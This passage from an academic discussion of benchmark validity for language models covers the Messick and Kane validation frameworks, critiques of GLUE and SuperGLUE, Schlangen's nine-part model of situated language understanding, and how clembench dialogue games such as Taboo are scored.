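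More natural data would not necessarily have helped. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model can usually answer a question about a banana's colour without using the picture. Bowman and Dahl similarly argue that naturally occurring text examples don't separate language skills from factual knowledge, and that scores may depend mostly on the knowledge. A designer can instead pair each question with two pictures that have different correct answers. A model that doesn't use the pictures will give the same answer both times, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%.

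The other links can still fail after this repair. If all the questions are about colour, a high score is evidence of seeing colours but not of common sense. If the test has only ten pairs of pictures, a few lucky guesses could change a model's rank. Contamination could also inflate the scores.

Schlangen adds that NLP researchers often used the same benchmark to train a model and to test it, whereas intelligence testers give a standard test to someone who learned to think elsewhere. A good score after training on dataset D shows that an algorithm can learn D. To argue that the model has learned the task, researchers would also want it to do well on a second dataset that turns the same task description into examples in a different way. Developers now often test a language model without first training it on the benchmark's examples. This is closer to intelligence testing, provided that the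 test items haven't leaked into the training text.

### Messick and Kane on inferences from scores

Measurement theorists have a general framework for checking a chain like Schlangen's. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of a score's meaning and the actions people base on it, rather than of the test. Besides construct underrepresentation, the other main threat to validity he identified was construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct.

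Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard or too easy. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that understate their knowledge of history. A reading test is too easy for someone who already knows the passage, and the questions about pictures were too easy in much the same way. But Messick warns that it can be hard to say what is irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematical ideas might distort a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it may be part of a broader construct such as "mathematical power". Testers need a theory of the construct to decide whether such a skill is irrelevant.

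Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned validation into the evaluation of an argument. The tester first writes down every inference and assumption between a test-taker's answers and the final conclusion or decision. Other people can then ask whether the argument is complete and coherent and its assumptions are plausible. Kane considers an interpretation valid if the tester has stated it clearly and supported it with appropriate evidence, so a vague interpretation fails even if nobody has found evidence against it.

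Messick discusses one of Kane's examples, a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane listed seven assumptions behind this use of the scores, but Messick thought he had missed one. A total score lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another, and Kane hadn't asked whether that was acceptable. The example shows a limit of the method, since reviewers can only evaluate the assumptions someone has thought to include.

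Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's approach to machine learning. They write the basic form as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of additional assumptions and I is the conclusion. The measurement alone doesn't imply the conclusion. They compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to cut off the conclusion.

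The main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers treated as a measure of progress in image classification. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. A researcher needs three inferences to conclude that models had become that much better at image classification in general.

| Inference | What the researcher concludes | Evidence |
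|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Models would have the same error rate on new images of the same kind | On a recreated version of ImageNet, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same |
| Extrapolation | The error rate would be similar on other image-classification benchmarks | Scores often drop sharply, but rankings mostly hold |
| Conceptualisation | The error rate reflects the task of image classification as people describe it in words | Each image has one correct label, though about 20% of images have several plausible ones |

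The scoring rule is another problem for the third inference. A model could give five guesses for each image and was marked correct if one of them matched the label. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports claims about which models are better, but that researchers should be cautious about what the error rates mean for image classification in general.

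The third inference is only about how well a model does a task. To claim that the model has a capability, a tester must also infer from good performance on the task that the model has the capabilities in C_T.

### Whether the argument needs a theory of the construct

Freiesleben has two objections to the approach of Messick and Kane. The first is that it makes construct validity very broad. Because Messick included the social consequences of testing, it is hard to say at what point in the process testers have established validity. The second is that testers who concentrate on what follows from a score may say too little about what the score is supposed to measure. This matters most for abstract constructs such as reasoning, because people don't agree on what they are.

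Freiesleben himself reports Kane's answer to the second objection. Kane distinguishes observable attributes from theoretical constructs, and thinks that inferences about constructs typically need a nomological network. Messick also relied on theory, since he expected a test's correlations with other measures to match the theory of the construct.

The two approaches are therefore more compatible than the objection suggests. A tester needs good sampling but no theory of reading to claim that a model would answer 80% of new questions from the same source, whereas claiming that the model can read also requires a network to explain what that means. The network doesn't show whether the sample was large enough or whether the scores are suitable for a particular decision, so the rest of Kane's argument is still needed.

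The objection is still a useful warning about practice. A benchmark maker could go through a checklist of inferences, report a large sample and a stable ranking, and never say what "reasoning" includes. This would fail Kane's standard because the interpretation is unclear, but the standard doesn't provide a way to fix it. Freiesleben's procedure does, because its first step is to write down the network.

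### GLUE, SuperGLUE and language understanding in general

The broader the capability a benchmark is said to measure, the more justification its scores need. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine English tasks with a public leaderboard that opened in 2018. Its makers wanted to encourage systems that could apply knowledge of a language to many tasks, as people do. According to Bowman and Dahl, models soon approached or exceeded human scores on all nine.

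In 2019, the makers of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, asked other NLP researchers for datasets. They had to leave most of these off the leaderboard because a model called BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of human crowdworkers on them. BERT did badly enough on eight tasks to leave room for improvement, but by 2021 newer models had made nearly all of that improvement. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

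Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that general benchmarks can't support claims about general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street story in which Grover visits a museum of everything. Its rooms include the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think the makers of general benchmarks choose tasks in a similarly haphazard way.

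GLUE's makers gathered about 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and ruled out many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, complicated formats or tasks that models already did too well on. The final tasks required models to classify single sentences or pairs of sentences. SuperGLUE added question answering and coreference, which is working out whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Raji and colleagues point out that GLUE did not explore pragmatics, the study of what people mean beyond their literal words. They also object that both benchmarks mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, and that no text-only test can thoroughly assess how well a system models the person it is talking to.

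In Schlangen's notation, a collection of n tasks covers the union of their capabilities, C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ. Adding a task either enlarges this union or leaves it unchanged, but without some account of C_L, nobody can tell how much is missing. SuperGLUE selected tasks partly by what BERT couldn't do, which is a sensible way to keep a leaderboard useful but gives little indication of how much of language the tasks cover.

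Raji and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that no dataset can measure a general capability because every dataset is finite and comes from a particular context. A vocabulary test with a hundred words is also finite, but it can support an estimate of how many words someone knows if the tester draws the words at random from a dictionary. GLUE's makers didn't sample its tasks from a comparable list of the parts of language understanding, so a high average supports a claim only about those nine tasks and perhaps others very like them. Raji and colleagues themselves write that they would expect the tasks of a genuine general test to come from a theory of the abilities involved.

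They recommend using benchmarks for specific tasks in a stated context. To study broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as building systematic sets of test items, analyzing a system's errors, and removing a component to see what it contributes (ablation).

### How often benchmark makers give the argument

In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and found construct validity among 22 recurring concerns. Bean and colleagues examined papers from six leading machine learning and NLP conferences to find out what benchmark makers do in practice.

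The review started with 46,114 articles, published from 2018 to 2024 at three of the conferences and from 2020 to 2024 at the others. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" in titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, including how its authors defined the phenomenon, chose the items and justified their claims.

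Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522 ≈ 0.41).

Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence for construct validity. This count is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and such a comparison need not involve predicting a correlation and then checking it. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In 12.3% of cases, the authors took all their items from easily available data.

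These figures are rough. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search also missed benchmarks that companies had released without publishing at these conferences. Still, only very large errors would change the overall finding that most authors say what they are measuring and far fewer show that their scores measure it.

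### Questions for a reading-comprehension benchmark

Psychologists often leave out the same information. *Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) lists six questions that researchers should answer in print. Four apply to any measure, and two apply only to measures that researchers have modified or created. SQuAD 2, an English reading-comprehension benchmark, shows what the answers might look like. In each item, a model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, then has to copy the answer from the paragraph or indicate that the paragraph doesn't contain one.

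**What is your construct?** "The ability to find information in a short English encyclopedia passage and to notice when it isn't there" would be a better answer than "reading comprehension", which is too vague. This definition excludes following a story, detecting irony, and searching for a suitable passage. The last exclusion matters because, as Subramonian and colleagues observe, the original SQuAD arguably changed what NLP researchers meant by "question answering", from mostly an open-ended search for information to answering questions about a given text.

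**Why and how did you select your measure?** Other researchers use SQuAD 2, which is a reason to expect comparable results but isn't evidence of validity. A tester could check that the answers depend on reading the passages by running the models without them. The tester should also report evidence against the benchmark. Bowman and Dahl note that the best models had long exceeded the human annotators' scores on SQuAD 2, while models at the top of such leaderboards could fail simple tests of the same skills. A small difference between two top models may therefore have little to do with reading.

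Choosing a benchmark by name is risky too. Cosmos QA is also a reading-comprehension benchmark, but its passages are personal narratives and its questions are multiple choice. Flake and Fried use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two instruments measure the same thing because they have similar names.

The tester should state which measure they used, including its version, the number of items and the exact instructions to the model. They should also say where the items came from. Crowdworkers wrote the questions for SQuAD, for example, and Bowman and Dahl think the usual way of crowdsourcing produces too many easy, repetitive examples.

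**How did you quantify it?** Flake and Fried point out that researchers can add up a ten-item questionnaire in 1,023 ways, one for each possible selection of items. SQuAD 2 has two standard scores, exact match and F1. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r),

where p is the share of the model's words that are in the key and r is the share of the key's words that are in the model's answer. If the key is "Coca-Cola Company" and the model answers "Coca-Cola", then p is 1 and r is 0.5. The answer gets an F1 of 0.67 but an exact match score of 0, although most people would accept it. The tester should also report separate scores for questions with and without an answer. If half the questions have no answer, a model that never answers anything would get 50% overall.

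**Did you modify the measure, or create a new one?** A tester might turn the questions into multiple choice, or let a chatbot reply in full sentences and have another model grade the replies. Flake and Fried would ask the tester to describe the change and explain the reason for it. The tester would also need new evidence that the score reflects the capability, because a model can sometimes find the right option by eliminating the others, and a grading model can make mistakes that an answer key can't.

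## A model of the capabilities behind situated understanding

It is much harder to say what a furniture-assembly robot must be able to do than what a test of copying answers out of Wikipedia paragraphs measures. The robot needs to know English, recognise screws, follow the job and guess what the person it is working with wants, often while that person is still speaking. Schlangen's *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (2023) divides this ability into nine parts. Five are knowledge domains, which are bodies of information the agent keeps. The other four are anchoring processes, through which the agent applies and updates that information during an interaction.

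He starts from a description of face-to-face conversation as a "direct, purposeful encounter of free and independent, but similar agents". Nobody can force a free agent to understand what a speaker meant, so speakers have to check. Independent agents can act at the same time, and they know different things because they have different histories. Because the encounter is direct, they have to make themselves understood with their own bodies, there and then. They can start talking because they are similar enough to assume that the other person sees the room and uses words in roughly the same way. They find out during the conversation how far that assumption holds.

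Schlangen doesn't say how engineers should build such an agent. A single large neural network could have all nine parts without a separate module for each.

### The five knowledge domains

In Schlangen's sense, an agent's language model is its knowledge of a language, not a program like ChatGPT. This knowledge connects words and sentences with their meanings and with the intentions people express through them, so an agent that can only produce well-formed sentences lacks part of it. The world model contains concepts, general facts and knowledge of how events usually unfold. Someone who hears "I couldn't put the coat into the suitcase because it was too small" needs to know about the sizes of things to work out that "it" refers to the suitcase. The agent brings both models to the conversation and rarely updates them.

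The other three domains change continuously. The situation model covers the agent's actual surroundings, any situation that people are talking about, and the social situation. If someone asks for help putting up a poster, the surroundings may include a roll of tape that would work but that nobody has mentioned. If a speaker reports seeing two people enter a room and then finding it empty, the listener is surprised because the reported situation still has two people in it. The social situation includes the participants and their relative status, which many languages mark in their grammar.

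The discourse model keeps track of what people have said and how it fits together. After "The nearly bankrupt company did not own a car", the "it" in "It was on the verge of collapse" has to refer to the company. If the first sentence said that the company did own a car, "it" could refer to the company or the car.

The agent model represents what people believe, want and intend. A guest who is offered coffee and replies "It's late" may be accepting or refusing, depending on whether the guest wants to stay awake. In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen adds that the agent model records which parts of the other models the agent takes to be shared, so it includes the agent's view of the common ground.

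### The four anchoring processes

Incremental processing means updating the situation, discourse and agent models while the other person is still speaking or acting. It helps people coordinate their turns and lets a listener nod or say "uh-huh" before the speaker has finished. Schlangen therefore treats it as enabling some devices of conversational grounding.

Conversational grounding can concern any of the five domains, but most immediately the discourse model. When two people discover a misunderstanding, they repair an overly optimistic assumption about what they shared. The repair may lead to incremental learning. Sometimes they only settle on a name to use for an object during the rest of the conversation. In other cases one of them learns a new word or fact, which can change the language and world models.

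Multimodal grounding depends on the situation model for the objects that a phrase or pointing gesture might refer to. It also covers facial expressions.

### The furniture job, turn by turn

In *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, Schlangen uses the furniture story to show how situated language differs from text. He doesn't assign its lines to the parts of his model, though one could.

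The person asks the robot to "fetch the box cutter from the drawer in the other room". The robot has to use its language model to recognise this as a request and its world model to work out that fetching includes coming back. Its situation model has to cover more than the room the robot is in. In the other room, the robot uses multimodal grounding to match the word "drawer" to the furniture in front of it.

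The robot then calls, "Which one, it's not in the one with the tools". The person's phrase suggested a single drawer, but the robot's updated situation model contains several, so it asks for clarification, which is part of conversational grounding. It needs a discourse model to use "one" for a drawer and "it" for the box cutter. It also needs an agent model to mention the tool drawer, because it is ruling out the place where the person would probably tell it to look.

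At step 24 of the instructions, the person looks at a screw and wonders whether it is the right type. The robot says "no, the other one". The person hasn't asked anything, so the discourse model contains no question for "no" to answer. The robot has to infer the question from where the person is looking, using multimodal grounding and its agent model. Its situation model has to include both screws and the current step. Incremental processing also matters, because the correction is most useful before the person starts turning the screw.

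The person answers, "Alright, so can you pass me the torx?" By saying "alright", the person accepts the correction. The rest is phrased as a question, so a robot without an agent model might say "yes" and do nothing. "Torx" also seems new to this robot, so it has to use its situation and world models to work out which tool would fit the screws.

Finally, the robot hands over a tool and says, "Sure, here you go. That's a torx then?" Choosing the tool required multimodal grounding, and the question is another instance of conversational grounding. If the person confirms the word, the robot adds it to its language model through incremental learning.

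Other readings of the story are possible. "Can you pass me" is such a common request that the robot might recognise it from its language model alone. Schlangen notes that knowledge of words is hard to separate from knowledge of the world. On the reading given here, each line needs at least four of the nine parts, so a wrong response would seldom show which part had failed.

The model is more informative about which capabilities a task leaves out. Schlangen applies it to visual dialogue, in which a system answers a series of questions about a picture. The system needs a limited discourse model for the earlier questions and a limited situation model for the picture. But one side only asks and the other only answers, so neither needs an agent model or conversational grounding. Embodied question answering, in which the system acts in a simulated environment, requires a more dynamic situation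 model but even less of a discourse model.

### The corner that benchmarks covered

Schlangen's two dimensions of language use, interactivity and shared context, help explain which parts of the model a test will exercise. A note left for a flatmate relies on a lot of shared context but has little interactivity, while a call to a helpline is highly interactive but relies on little shared context. When both are low, the reader may be able to understand a text without thinking about its author. The agent model and the anchoring processes matter more as either dimension increases.

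Children begin with face-to-face conversation and reach technical writing only through schooling, whereas NLP researchers began with formal writing and have been moving slowly towards conversation. Schlangen was concerned about how this order affects evaluation, though he doesn't think it has to matter for machines. In 2023, he claimed that all the large general benchmarks, including BIG-bench and HELM, covered only the corner where both dimensions are low, and that nobody had proposed a standard method for testing the rest. Since benchmarks influence what researchers work on, this gap could hold back the whole field.

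The claim about methods is now out of date. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) describes a growing set of tests in which success depends on an exchange over several turns, and *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that recent ones increasingly include simulated users. In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) observe that developers now usually publish a new model's scores on standard benchmarks along with its ranking from LM Arena, where people bring their own requests and choose which model's response they prefer. Conversations there are interactive, but no tester controls what they cover.

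Single-turn tests are still common, though. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that many training and evaluation methods rely mainly on single-turn data. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) compares its multilingual benchmark with 16 others and finds that only one, Multi-IF, has more than one turn. Multi-IF's makers wrote the turns in advance, so the model's replies don't change them.

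Adding turns also adds little shared context. A simulated user who types requests has no history with the model and isn't in a room with it. Each side waits for the other's complete message, so the exchange can test the discourse model and requests for clarification but barely tests incremental processing. Testers seem to have increased interactivity much more than shared context.

### Whether the model is a nomological network

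Schlangen presents the nine parts as the nomological network behind his proposed tests. He names constructs, relates them to one another, and links them to features of tests. But most of the relations have the form "A enables B" or "A updates B", and neither form predicts how test scores will correlate.

Suppose no system can do well on a test of conversational grounding without incremental processing. If 80 of 100 systems pass a test of incremental processing, and 20 of those 80 also pass the grounding test, the correlation between the two results is 0.25. If only 30 systems pass the test of incremental processing, and 20 of those also pass the grounding test, the correlation is 0.76. Both sets of results fit the dependency, because every system that passes the grounding test also passes the test of incremental processing.

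If the grounding test uses devices that require incremental processing, the dependency rules out a system that passes it but fails the test of incremental processing. Schlangen says only that certain devices, such as nodding along, require incremental processing. A chatbot can ask for clarification without it, by reading a whole message and then asking what it meant.

To find out whether conversation updates the robot's language model, a tester would teach the robot the word "torx" and compare its behaviour before and after, because correlations between different robots' scores would not show this.

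Schlangen explicitly calls only one claim falsifiable, namely that researchers will find something like these representations inside models that understand situated language. Probes of a model's internal states can test this, but a positive result would not show how the scores should relate.

To turn the model into a network that meets Cronbach and Meehl's requirements, researchers would have to add tests for as many of the nine parts as possible and predict the direction and relative size of the correlations. For example, scores on a negotiation game might correlate more strongly with a test of agent modelling than with a vocabulary test, while scores on a word-guessing game might show the reverse. Researchers should also include some abilities outside the model, such as arithmetic, and predict weaker correlations with them.

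Schlangen would also need a rule for combining the parts if he wanted a single score for situated understanding. An average can hide a missing part, while taking the lowest score would give 0 to a system with perfect scores in four domains and no agent model. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reject the idea of a single scale of understanding. In one example, someone carrying something heavy calls out "door!" A bystander may know what a door is and still not realise that they should open it. Sahlgren and Carlsson's argument supports reporting a separate score for each part.

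It is also unclear whether these are the right nine parts. Hakimov and colleagues, a group that includes Schlangen, sorted 14 games into five clusters by the capability each mainly tests:

- lexical and world knowledge
- grounded reference
- discourse and grounding
- strategic and social reasoning
- spatial reasoning and planning

This grouping merges the language and world models and puts the discourse model in a cluster with conversational grounding. It adds planning but has no separate cluster for incremental processing or incremental learning. A practical grouping of games doesn't have to match a theory of the agent, but a tester would expect different sets of scores to correlate depending on which list they used.

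*Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) divides games into just two families, verbal games and visuospatial games (those involving grids and spatial arrangements). This division is coarse, but it easily yields the prediction that training on one verbal game should help a model more with another verbal game than with a visuospatial one.

### Formal and functional competence

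*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides language ability differently, into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as the rule that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" rather than "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also draws on abilities that aren't specific to language.

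They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. The areas that respond to sentences don't respond when people do arithmetic or think about what someone else believes. Some people with severe brain damage have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess.

| Schlangen | Nearest counterpart in Mahowald and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Language model | Formal competence |
| World model | World knowledge (functional) |
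| Situation and discourse models | Situation modelling (functional) |
| Agent model | Social reasoning (functional) |
| Four anchoring processes | None |
| None | Formal reasoning, such as logic and mathematics (functional) |

Mahowald and colleagues expect models to be good at formal tasks and uneven at functional ones. They also speculate that a model would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms to master both. Schlangen makes no claim about mechanisms, but his model implies that two systems with the same grammar, knowledge and social reasoning could perform very differently in conversation. For example, both might correctly answer written questions about what a character in a story believes, while only one notices that its partner has misunderstood. The formal-functional distinction would not lead a tester to expect that difference.

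Studies of models during training support separating grammar from social reasoning. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed the model OLMo 2 on two kinds of test. The first was BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones and covers mainly formal competence. OLMo 2 got more than 80% of BLiMP items right after training on 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The second used false-belief stories, in which a character doesn't know that something has changed. The model needed at least 300 billion tokens before its results on these stories stayed above chance.

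The difference can be much smaller. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), Pythia-1.4b scored 0.824 on BLiMP and averaged 0.757 across three functional tests. This gap of 0.067 means little because the tests may not be equally hard. Schlangen also separates linguistic knowledge from the agent model, so even a large gap would not favour one account over the other.

*Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) gives some support to a finer division. It examined how models use determiners, such as "a" and "the", and found that predicting the right determiner, combining determiners productively with nouns and using them appropriately in discourse are separate skills. The choice between "a" and "the" often depends on what the speakers have already mentioned, information that Schlangen would assign to the discourse model.

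The evidence for separate mechanisms is mixed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied five models on ten tasks. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to perform it. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another. The formal circuits did perform other formal tasks better than functional ones, which suggests that formal tasks may have some mechanisms in common.

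To compare the two accounts directly, testers would need conversations between partners and models matched on grammar, knowledge and social reasoning. *RankJudge* (2026) reports a consistent finding that success on single-turn tests does not carry over to several turns. Schlangen's model would suggest this, but *RankJudge* also points to errors that build up from turn to turn. If a model gets each turn right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get through ten turns without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so it could do badly in long conversations without lacking any special conversational ability.

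In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) divide what a learner can experience into five "world scopes": small text collections, the internet, perception, physical action and social life. They predict that a learner that has only watched videos will probably be unable to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee, because it has never thrown anything. Schlangen's model doesn't predict this, because it doesn't specify where the agent's knowledge of plates has to come from. The frisbee question can't settle whether this knowledge requires physical experience, because a language model may have read the answer. Schlangen also points out that the order of the scopes is backwards for humans, who interact with others long before they can read.

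### Understanding as a symptom and as a commitment

A tester who takes the robot's choice of screw as evidence that it has the right situation model is treating the response as a symptom of an inner state. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, notes that this inference fails when someone blurts out the right answer without thinking, because that person has not understood the question. Moore considers reliable behaviour necessary for understanding but thinks it may not be enough. On this view, an internal representation is enough if it is sufficiently similar to the one the speaker intended.

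Schlangen argues that in most real situations people treat a response as a commitment. He alludes to "computer says no", a catchphrase from the British comedy series *Little Britain*. Someone who gets that answer wants to know why, and who will take responsibility if the reason is bad.

Testers can examine some of this by challenging the robot's "no, the other one" and scoring whether it gives a good reason, such as the part number in the instructions. Schlangen accepts that giving reasons may be a normal topic for NLP research, but doubts that commitment can ever be separated from human involvement.

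Suppose two shops sell the same robot with the same software, but only the first pays for the damage if the robot's advice ruins a wardrobe. The robots would get the same score on any test, even though only the first shop's customers have someone accountable for the advice. The score is still useful to that shop, which needs to know how often the robot is wrong before it promises to pay. But even a perfect score would not oblige the other shop to make the same promise.

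Schlangen suggests that language models may be able to model language understanding, but that the answer to whether they understand language "has to be *no*". This conclusion depends on counting commitment as part of understanding. Moore also thinks it is misleading to say that current models understand, but Moore's reason is that their representations are too unlike people's. On Moore's view, a robot with the right representations could understand "the other one" even if nobody was accountable for what it did next.

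## Dialogue games as tests built from the model

Helping someone assemble furniture is a realistic job for a robot, but Schlangen thinks it would make a bad test. When he wrote in 2023, the task was far beyond the technology of the time, partly because of the physical skills involved. It also doesn't isolate language abilities well enough. A robot that handed over the wrong tool might have misunderstood the word "torx", or it might have failed to grip the right one.

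Schlangen proposes dialogue games as tests. A dialogue game is a constructed activity with a start, an end and a goal that players reach mainly by producing and understanding language. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's idea that a game's rules make its goal harder to reach than necessary. In football, players have to get the ball into the net but can't carry it there. In the word game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to say a certain word without using that word or a few related ones. A test designer can choose rules like these so that players need a particular capability to reach the goal.

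### Environment, setting and game

Schlangen divides the designer's choices into three groups. The environment covers the objects in the game and what players can do to them. The setting covers how players can interact with each other. The game proper covers the goal, the roles and what each player knows.

Suppose two players have to assemble something from a pile of parts. If the parts are ordinary screws, both players already have a word for them. If they are strange abstract shapes, the players have to agree on descriptions, which takes more conversational grounding. If the players can't see the parts, they rely more on their world models and on what they already have in common. If the parts move during the game, the players have to update their situation models far more often than they would for a still picture.

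The setting also affects which capabilities a game tests. Speech demands more multimodal grounding and incremental processing than typed messages do, because it conveys tone of voice and reaches the listener bit by bit. Players who can't see each other have to put into words what they might otherwise show with a nod. A designer may want this, but it makes the test less like ordinary conversation. Players who know they are looking at the same scene can take much of it for granted, while players with different scenes have to establish what they share by talking. Repeated rounds with the same partner let players reuse what they settled earlier, which involves incremental learning and the agent model.

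Fixed roles, like those of asker and answerer in visual dialogue, reduce the need for conversational grounding and a detailed agent model. Schlangen also distinguishes cooperative players from collaborative ones. Cooperative players do their best with whatever their partner requests, while collaborative players treat the goal as shared and offer help without being asked, as the robot does when it says "no, the other one".

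Players don't always behave as the designer intended. In MeetUp, a game from Schlangen's group, two people who can't see each other move through separate copies of a virtual environment and have to end up in the same room. The designers wanted them to collaborate, but often one player stopped moving and answered the other's questions.

Schlangen also sorts games by their goals, though most real games combine several types.

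| Type of game | What the players do | What it makes more important |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Identify an object | Multimodal grounding and matching situation models |
| Information | Ask for and give information | The world model or situation model, depending on the topic |
| Construction | Arrange objects | Coordinating the anchoring processes |
| Navigation | Go somewhere or direct someone | Spatial language and a complex situation model |
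| Negotiation | Reach an agreement | The agent model |
| Teaching | Teach or learn something | Incremental learning and changes to the world model |

He ranks many of the options by complexity, placing speech above typing, a changing environment above a static one, and equal roles above fixed ones. Exchanging information ranks above identifying an object, and negotiating ranks above both. The ranking is only a partial order. For example, a spoken game about a still picture and a typed game about a moving scene each have one of the more complex options, so neither ranks above the other.

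Visual dialogue is near the bottom of this order. TEACh is more complex because one player directs another around a simulated home to do chores such as putting all the plates on the table. If two models do about equally well at one game, Schlangen would give the higher rank to the one that does better at a more complex game.

### How clembench produces a score

Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023), including Schlangen, turned the proposal into *clembench*, software for testing chatbots. The first version had five games, one of them in three variants, and 250 game instances, such as a particular word to guess.

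A program called the game master runs each episode. It sends each player a prompt that explains the rules, checks the reply and passes on whatever the other player should see. The same model usually plays both roles, but it gets a separate prompt for each, so the guesser in Taboo never sees the describer's secret word.

The prompts also specify a format. In Taboo, the describer has to begin with "CLUE:" and the guesser with "GUESS:". If a player breaks the rules, the game master aborts the episode, though in some games it first asks the player again. Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that the checks reject even slight variations, but they preferred this to having the program interpret the content of a reply.

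Each game has two results. One is the percentage of episodes that the players completed without an abort. The other is the average quality of play in those completed episodes, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall score, called the clemscore, combines the averages across games:

clemscore = (average % completed × average quality) / 100.

Suppose two invented models, Ash and Birch, play Taboo and a drawing game.

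| | Taboo: completed, quality | Drawing: completed, quality | Averages | clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 100%, 50 | 100%, 70 | 100%, 60 | 60 |
| Birch | 90%, 85 | 60%, 75 | 75%, 80 | 60 |

Ash always uses the right format but gives mediocre clues. Birch plays much better, but a quarter of its episodes end early, perhaps because it writes "Here is my clue:" instead of "CLUE:". If a programmer relaxed the format check so that Birch completed every episode at the same quality, its clemscore would rise from 60 to 80 without any change to the model.

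Another problem, as *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) explains, is that a game with no completed episodes has no quality score, so it drops out of the quality average. This affected a close comparison in 2023, when Anthropic's Claude 1.3 had a clemscore of 37.06 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had 37.02. Claude had completed no drawing games, so its average quality of 49.6 came from the other games. If the drawing game had counted as a quality of 0, Claude's clemscore would have been about 31.8.

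### Taboo

In one successful episode, the target word was "street" and the describer could not use "road", "asphalt" or "drive". The describer wrote, "A place where cars and people share the same space", and the guesser answered "Street". The quality score is 100 for a correct first guess, 50 for a correct second guess, 33 for a correct third and 0 otherwise.

The describer has more to do when the first guess is wrong. Schlangen and colleagues report an episode in which the model Llama-3.1-405B had to describe "ugly". Its clue mentioned something "not pleasing to the eye", and the guesser answered "eyesore". The describer then needed a clue that would distinguish the quality of being ugly from an ugly thing.

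Chalamalasetti and colleagues argue that Taboo tests the language and world models, because players have to connect words with descriptions of concepts. The forbidden words also test whether a model can apply a rule. A table in clembench's *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents* adds incremental learning and processing to the abilities Taboo tests. Listing incremental processing seems to be a mistake, at least in Schlangen's sense, because the guesser always receives a finished message. The same table lists conversational grounding for a map game, although the game's only player has no partner to reach an understanding with.

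A model can also succeed at Taboo by reciting a dictionary definition it saw in training. If the guesser gets the word immediately, the describer never has to adapt to a partner. Vocabulary also affects the score. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, average quality was 86.67 for common target words and 56.67 for rare ones.

A model can fail for reasons that have little to do with describing concepts. The game master aborted one episode because the describer left out "CLUE:". The quality score leaves out aborted episodes, which can make it misleading. When GPT-4 gave clues to GPT-3.5, the average quality was 93.59, compared with 76.19 when GPT-4 played both roles. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 completed only 39 of 59 episodes and found the word in 37, while GPT-4 playing with itself completed 56 and found the word in 48. The mixed pair's score may be higher because its aborted episodes included many of the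 harder words.

### The reference game

In the reference game, each player sees three five-by-five grids with some cells filled with an X. One player describes the target grid, and the other, who sees the grids in a shuffled order, has to pick it. Chalamalasetti and colleagues link the game to the situation model, and to the world model when a player uses a comparison such as "looks like a T".

In one episode the target was a hollow square. GPT-4 described it as "Filled as a square frame" and then, as the guesser, picked the right grid. Claude wrote "Filled as cross" and also picked the right grid.

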